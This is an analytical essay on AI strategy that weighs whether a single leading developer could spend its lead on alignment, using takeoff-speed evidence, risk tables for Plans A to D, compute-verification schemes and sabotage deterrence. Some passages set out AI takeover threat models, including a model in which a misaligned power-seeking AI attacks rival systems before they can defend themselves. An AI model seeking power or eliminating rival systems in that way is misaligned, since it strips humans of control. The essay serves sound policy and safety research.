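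A lead helps most when the need for safety work peaks briefly, and much less when the need is permanent. If the leader always had to spend a fifth of its effort on safety, its rivals spent none, and speed were proportional to effort, its lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month. A six-month lead would last 30 months. A leader with much more compute than its rivals could keep doing this safety work indefinitely without falling behind, so in this case the compute advantage is more useful than the lead.

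The curve also depends on how much risk a developer will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate contour for each level of risk, and a developer that wants more safety faces a higher contour, and so a higher tax. The contours are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI. Two developers with equal leads could then disagree by years about how long to pause if one accepts a 10 percent risk and the other only 1 percent.

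### Automating safety research first

Unlike most technologies, AI can do the research that determines its own safety tax. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) concludes that the tax falls if AI speeds up safety research before capability research, and rises if the order is reversed.

If a stage of development needs as much safety work as capability work, the tax is 100 percent. If AI then makes safety researchers five times as productive and capability researchers only twice as productive, the tax in money or staff time falls to 40 percent. If the two speed-ups are swapped, it rises to 250 percent. A leader could therefore get more safety work done during its lead by training AI to do safety research well before the pause begins.

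Cotton-Barratt suspects the less favourable order is more likely, because safety work is harder to measure and may need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability work does not.

According to the essay, alignment is hardest at mild to moderate superintelligence. AI at about human level would struggle to build an independent power base or run a rival laboratory in secret. By the time AI is far beyond humans, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise it. In between, AI may be superhuman at improving itself but not yet at alignment.

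In a comment on the essay, Will Aldred doubted that this judgement would arrive in time. Aldred put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40 percent, even if it did what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that safe AI development needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. Researchers could train this skill on simpler problems whose answers they already know.

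A peak that late would come after the hypothetical company's handoff. The company would use three months before the peak and leave its AI systems only one month to get past it. The pause would still be useful if it made those systems good at safety research, but a company that expected a late peak should keep more time in reserve.

### What a faster takeoff does to a lead

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

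The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. A leader that protects its lead this way makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast takeoff is.

According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the recent trend on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index is 29 points a year. The best released models have improved by about 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, a six-month lead is a gap of 7 points at the slower pace and 14.5 at the faster one. Faster progress therefore turns the same lead in months into a larger gap in capability, which gives the leader more power over its rivals.

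But when progress speeds up, rivals need fewer months to close the same gap in points. If the hypothetical company's rivals also start improving by 29 points a year, they will close the earlier 7-point gap in only 2.9 months. That is too short for a three-month pause, even before subtracting anything for theft or a reserve. The company keeps its six-month lead only if its own acceleration has already widened the gap.

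A fast takeoff also leaves less time for safety work outside the pause, which makes each month of pause more valuable. Suppose that three months of ordinary development include as much safety work as one month of pause. A 36-month takeoff then provides 12 months of safety work and a six-month takeoff only two. The lognormal model gives these chances of success:

| Takeoff | Median need | Without a pause | With a three-month pause |
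|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6 months | 76% | 82% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 14% | 43% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 1% | 10% |

With the same median need, the pause adds 29 points in the fast takeoff but only 6 in the slow one. The last row covers the possibility that speed could make the work harder, because results from one model may not carry over to a much stronger successor and people have less time to notice when they don't. If the median need triples, most of the pause's extra value disappears.

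AI may help researchers keep up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments need compute and labour in equal measure, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Later ideas are also harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

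If safety researchers sped up tenfold too, a three-month pause would give them time for 30 months' worth of work. The people who have to approve the results would speed up much less. A board, a court or a foreign government would still need weeks or months to understand what has changed, and at 29 points a year the frontier moves 2.4 points each month they deliberate. The company can prepare by agreeing with its board and its government, before takeoff, on what evidence would justify ending the pause.

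### How fast takeoff might be

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show an even sharper change. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. It has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, so six months of progress at the old rate now takes 26 days.

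gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use compute that had been waiting for it. If so, the pace should eventually slow. A leader would still have reason to worry, because a rival with a similar backlog could catch up just as suddenly. Kaplan also points out that this kind of loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming, so it captures only part of a model's progress.

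Forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, an even stronger system, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If both forecasts come true, that AI will arrive within months of the superhuman AI researcher.

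Even if AI research is automated early, takeoff may not be fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, more capable AI must provide more research labour, that labour must produce more useful research despite limited compute, and that research must lead to even better AI. The recent doubling shows that compute is not yet a tight limit, though it could become one.

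Other limits may also slow takeoff. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that work that cannot be done in parallel could hold back even millions of automated researchers. In August the AI Futures Project found that very fast takeoffs became less likely once its model included the training runs needed to use better methods. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 25 percent chance that unknown obstacles would make one stage of takeoff last at least six months.

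At the other extreme, Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The evidence now makes a takeoff lasting months plausible enough that a leader should prepare for it, but a takeoff lasting years remains possible.

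### Which claims hold in which case

Takeoff speed also affects the other three claims. A faster takeoff increases racing pressure because a rival's hidden three-month lead amounts to about 7 points instead of 3.5. This pressure does less harm when alignment is easy, since a careful developer then loses little time.

A fast takeoff gives the leader more power to enforce nonproliferation but less time to arrange it peacefully. It also makes theft more rewarding. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

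A single decision-maker is most useful when several developers would not have time to negotiate. But a single leader would then also have less time to settle its own internal disputes.

The table assumes a leader that is six months ahead and willing to use that lead to work on safety. Alignment is easy if it takes about a month, intermediate if it takes about six months, and hard if it takes five years or more.

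| Alignment | Slow takeoff, lasting years | Fast takeoff, lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | **Spending the lead on alignment:** holds, but adds little<br>**Less racing:** makes little difference<br>**Nonproliferation:** months of delay only<br>**Easier coordination:** holds, but rivals could also manage | **Spending the lead on alignment:** holds<br>**Less racing:** holds only if the leader becomes dominant<br>**Nonproliferation:** holds only if the leader becomes dominant<br>**Easier coordination:** holds if the leader acts as one |
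| Intermediate | **Spending the lead on alignment:** holds, with a moderate gain<br>**Less racing:** holds only if rivals stay far behind<br>**Nonproliferation:** months of delay only<br>**Easier coordination:** holds weakly, since rivals have time to negotiate | **Spending the lead on alignment:** strongest here, if the leader has prepared<br>**Less racing:** fails unless the leader becomes dominant<br>**Nonproliferation:** needs dominance and an AI the leader can trust<br>**Easier coordination:** strong if the leader acts as one |
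| Hard | **Spending the lead on alignment:** fails<br>**Less racing:** fails at a lead of months<br>**Nonproliferation:** holds only for a power that can enforce a long halt<br>**Easier coordination:** holds only if that power also stops itself | **Spending the lead on alignment:** fails<br>**Less racing:** fails<br>**Nonproliferation:** fails unless the leader can enforce a halt without dangerous AI<br>**Easier coordination:** lets the leader stop itself, but not its rivals |

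## Comparing the alternatives and the cost of reaching a single leader

A careful leader with a few months to spend on alignment is safer than a reckless one, but it may still be more dangerous than several developers that all slow down. The comparison also has to include the danger of creating a single leader.

### A race, a leader or a common rule

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the US and China agree to slow AI down together, an option it calls Plan A. It also describes what the US might do instead. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, estimated how each option would turn out if the US tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026) collects his estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*, along with five of the authors' odds that each option will actually happen:

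| Option | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | No takeover by misaligned AI | Great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation buys more time | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
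| Plan B: the US sabotages China's AI and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan A: a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

Plan C is the modest form of the single-leader argument. Lifland thinks it improves on an unrestrained race by 15 percentage points, compared with 47 for a common rule. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than the race, so most of its benefit must come from the leader taking more care.

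Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, but not in the exact numbers. His table implies a 28 percent risk of takeover under Plan A, while his co-author Greenblatt had earlier put the risk at 7 percent for a similar plan. Another co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Gan's estimate of 6 percent for a common rule is at the low end, partly because the model assumes that every laboratory obeys the rule.

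Plan A is also the least likely option in the table, though 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the odds of Plan A or something like it slightly higher, at 5 to 20 percent. Whether low odds are a reason to prefer a single leader depends on what happens if negotiations fail. If failure led to Plan D, trying for Plan A would beat a guaranteed Plan C only if it had more than a 32 percent chance of success. If the US could still fall back on Plan C, trying would have almost no downside. Kokotajlo says the US could negotiate first under any of the plans.

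### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, a US President proposes the slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. China is behind, so it gains from an enforced tie. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. He describes three steps:

1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
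2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

Alexander says the authors expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto writes that within a year, inspectors would account for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Governments would offer money and amnesty to people who handed over chips that nobody could trace. All new training would stop in the meantime, but companies could keep running their existing models.

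Inspectors also need to know what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the network cables that record the data passing through. The owner commits to these records in advance, and inspectors then check random samples in a facility with no outside connection. If 1 percent of the records came from forbidden training, and each sample reliably revealed what it contained, 500 samples would detect it 99 percent of the time. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to develop, so governments would have to start before they needed it.

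In 2030 training resumes under principles almost opposite to those of the single-leader strategy. Developers publish nearly all their research, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. They use it to work on alignment until 2040, or longer if necessary.

Hidden chips limit how long such an agreement can last. By the square-root rule used earlier, a secret project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would do research at 12 percent of the speed possible with all of them. The paper calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Better chips and methods would gradually make cheating easier, and arms-control treaties often collapse.

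If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be worse than the original, because Kokotajlo expects the world to have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by then. By the same rule, research would go roughly 3 to 10 times as fast. The proposal would therefore put new data centres where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. China would build in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy its own chips before the other seized them.

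When the plan was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that researchers might find a method so efficient that it needed no large data centre, and wanted to restrict what they could publish. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan already slows the search for better methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

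The plan also requires the leading country to give up its lead. Kokotajlo compares this to nuclear nonproliferation in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), but thinks the leader has more reason to hold back this time, because superintelligence could turn on the country that built it or help a President become a dictator at home. The first is very unlikely with nuclear weapons, and the second would be difficult.

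### Rules without a treaty

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One of his group's ideas is to make companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. IFP suggests a similar shift, but only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move compute to uses such as serving customers and developing applications.

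Under a 20 percent limit, a company that now uses half its compute for research would slow to 63 percent of its present speed, according to the square-root rule. But the limit is a share of a growing total. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about eight months 20 percent of it would equal the amount the company now uses for research. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the pace down.

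An American company could probably accept the rule without being overtaken by China. If it has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese laboratory, as Parrack estimates, and the Chinese laboratory uses half of its own for research, the American company would still have 1.4 times as much research compute and work about 1.2 times as fast. This changes the case for a single leader, because the domestic race could slow without a merger or using up the national lead.

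The US government has chosen a weaker rule. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows for parts of it to become law later. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies would police each other.

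Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. An audit might expose a careless company, but a company that passes still gains from being first, and the race to be first causes most of the danger in Gan's model. The Accord is therefore a poor test of whether a common rule can replace a single leader.

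### Outrunning everyone else

A company can become the single leader by pulling away from its rivals. Given Parrack's figure for the American advantage in compute, an American laboratory that used all its compute for research would take almost seven months to add six months to its lead over a Chinese one, and would do no safety work in that time. If it used only twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would need more than 14 months, which is most of an 18-month takeoff. It might not pull away from domestic rivals that have as many chips.

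The extra lead also gives the world less time than it seems to. If a leader gains six months and then pauses until its rival catches up, the frontier is where the rival would have taken it anyway, and the leader has only moved its safety work to a later stage. The roadmap's case for a late pause applies here too, but the leader has to get through the earlier stages with less safety work. The rival may also copy the leader's methods and catch up sooner.

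### Merging the western projects

In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. Merging the projects would end most competition between Western companies, but they think regulation could also reduce it. The effect on the race with China is less clear. By the square-root rule, three equal companies that pooled their chips would work about 1.7 times as fast as one of them alone. But a large project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

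The alternatives are most evenly matched on security. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would attack it harder and perhaps earlier. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more employees and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would probably make theft harder for most criminals and governments, but might not for China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive. They see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies, though they admit they are not security experts.

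This may underestimate the advantage of having only one target. A thief needs to break into only the weakest project. If three projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. A merged project would be safer unless attackers' extra effort raised its chance of losing its weights from 20 percent to above 49 percent. The advantage shrinks if the three projects share weaknesses, or if the easiest one to steal from has a much worse model. A merger also would not remove hidden flaws in equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from today's supply chains could contain Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage, and that replacing them would take years.

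Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose merging, mainly because of the concentration of power described earlier. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who accepts the 75 percent used in the worked example would expect much more benefit from reducing competition, and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

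Some people support a merger now because they think one is inevitable and would rather plan it well. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it is inevitable. Expensive training reduces the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs, two projects can both make a profit. The government can work with companies through contracts instead. It could also stop a leader from becoming dominant by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement finds a government takeover more plausible than Hadshar and Davidson do, because AI companies are unpopular, emergency powers already exist, and a politician could outdo rivals by promising a takeover.

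### Stopping rivals by force

The third route is to keep others from building advanced AI at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. The sabotage might begin with secret damage to training runs, move on to cyberattacks against power supplies, and end with the bombing of data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep every state from trying.

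*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before anyone gets it. Without that advantage, winning the race matters much less.

A longer lead can make an attack more likely. Suppose a state considers being dominated a loss of 100 and a major war a loss of 200. Sabotage would certainly stop the leader but has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, so its expected loss is 40. The state attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40 percent. A few months' lead in a slow takeoff might stay below that level, while an openly announced plan for dominance probably would not. If the leader credibly promised to share the benefits and respect the state's independence, and this halved the loss from being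 dominated, the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

Supporters of a single leader have several replies. A rival may not notice in time, because from outside a data centre a breakthrough in methods looks like ordinary work. Sabotage may delay the leader by only a few weeks, and a nuclear-armed leader can threaten to retaliate. A government that doubts superintelligence is close will not risk a war over it. But these same conditions also make deterrence unreliable. A rival that cannot tell how close the leader is to superintelligence might attack far too early, or wait until only a large attack would work.

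The threat of sabotage can also support an agreement. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the plan's arrangement for destroying data centres as a version of MAIM. The important difference is that both countries would agree in advance on what they could destroy and could check each other's activities before deciding to destroy anything.

The US could sabotage China's AI to lengthen its own lead, as in Plan B. Lifland gives Plan B a 50 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, compared with 40 percent for Plan C, because it might gain a year or two. But Hamamoto reports that the authors consider the risk of war high and even a well-run Plan B much worse than Plan A. They also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown. In their scenario, the US refuses to let other countries verify its promises, cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage,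 and by 2031 the President has to choose between handing power to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

### Several superintelligences instead of one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein question the goal of having a single leader. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, they argue that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each had a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single superintelligence would give humanity a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. Among a large number, about a tenth would be aligned and could defend human interests, and people might have some influence as members of a coalition.

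How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems people need. If each of ten superintelligences has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent. The chance of at least two is 26 percent, and of at least three only 7 percent. A single system would have a 10 percent chance, so ten are safer only if one or two aligned systems are enough. If developers use the same methods and make the same mistakes, the systems may all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the advantage disappears. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that humans could die in a long war between superintelligences. If such wars were likely enough, relying on one system could be safer.

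They then ask when a single superintelligence would emerge. In their model, the first power-seeking AI attacks the others as soon as it can, and the second tries to prepare a defence. One AI ends up in control if

A < L + D,

where A is the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the second AI's lag. With a lag of six months and a one-month defence, the first AI wins if it can prepare its attack in less than seven months. If the lag were one month, it would have less than two. A longer lead gives a careful developer more time, but it also gives a misaligned AI more time to eliminate every system that could oppose it.

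Matolcsi expects one power to dominate eventually, because he finds it hard to believe that hostile states could keep developing better weapons forever without one of them winning. If he is right, the only questions are when and how this will happen. But similar predictions have failed before. Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end with a world government, a collapse of civilisation or human extinction, unless something quite unforeseen happened.

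Even if the prediction is right this time, it doesn't justify hurrying. If the balance of power had a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it would last 50 years on average. Developers could spend those years working on alignment, and governments could try to agree on a shared authority instead of submitting to the winner of a race. The argument is a better reason to plan for dominance than to seek it.

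### What the company could gain by negotiating

The hypothetical company expects a 55 percent risk of catastrophe if it pauses for three months and moves its research compute to safety research. Suppose its government offers to sabotage the foreign competitor. The sabotage has an even chance of gaining the company three more months or nothing. In Gan's model, a six-month pause would lower the risk to 37 percent. Assuming a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, the sabotage makes the world safer only if its chance of starting one is below about 17 percent.

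The government could instead try to negotiate a joint 12-month pause with the foreign competitor's government, while binding the two domestic competitors by law. If everyone moved their research compute to safety, the risk would fall to about 14 percent. Suppose a failed negotiation would use up one month of the company's planned pause and leave it with a 62 percent risk. Negotiating would then be worthwhile if it had at least a 15 percent chance of success. Fifteen percent is the top of the range given for Plan A, but a one-year pause would require much less of both countries than a decade of shared inspections and published research.
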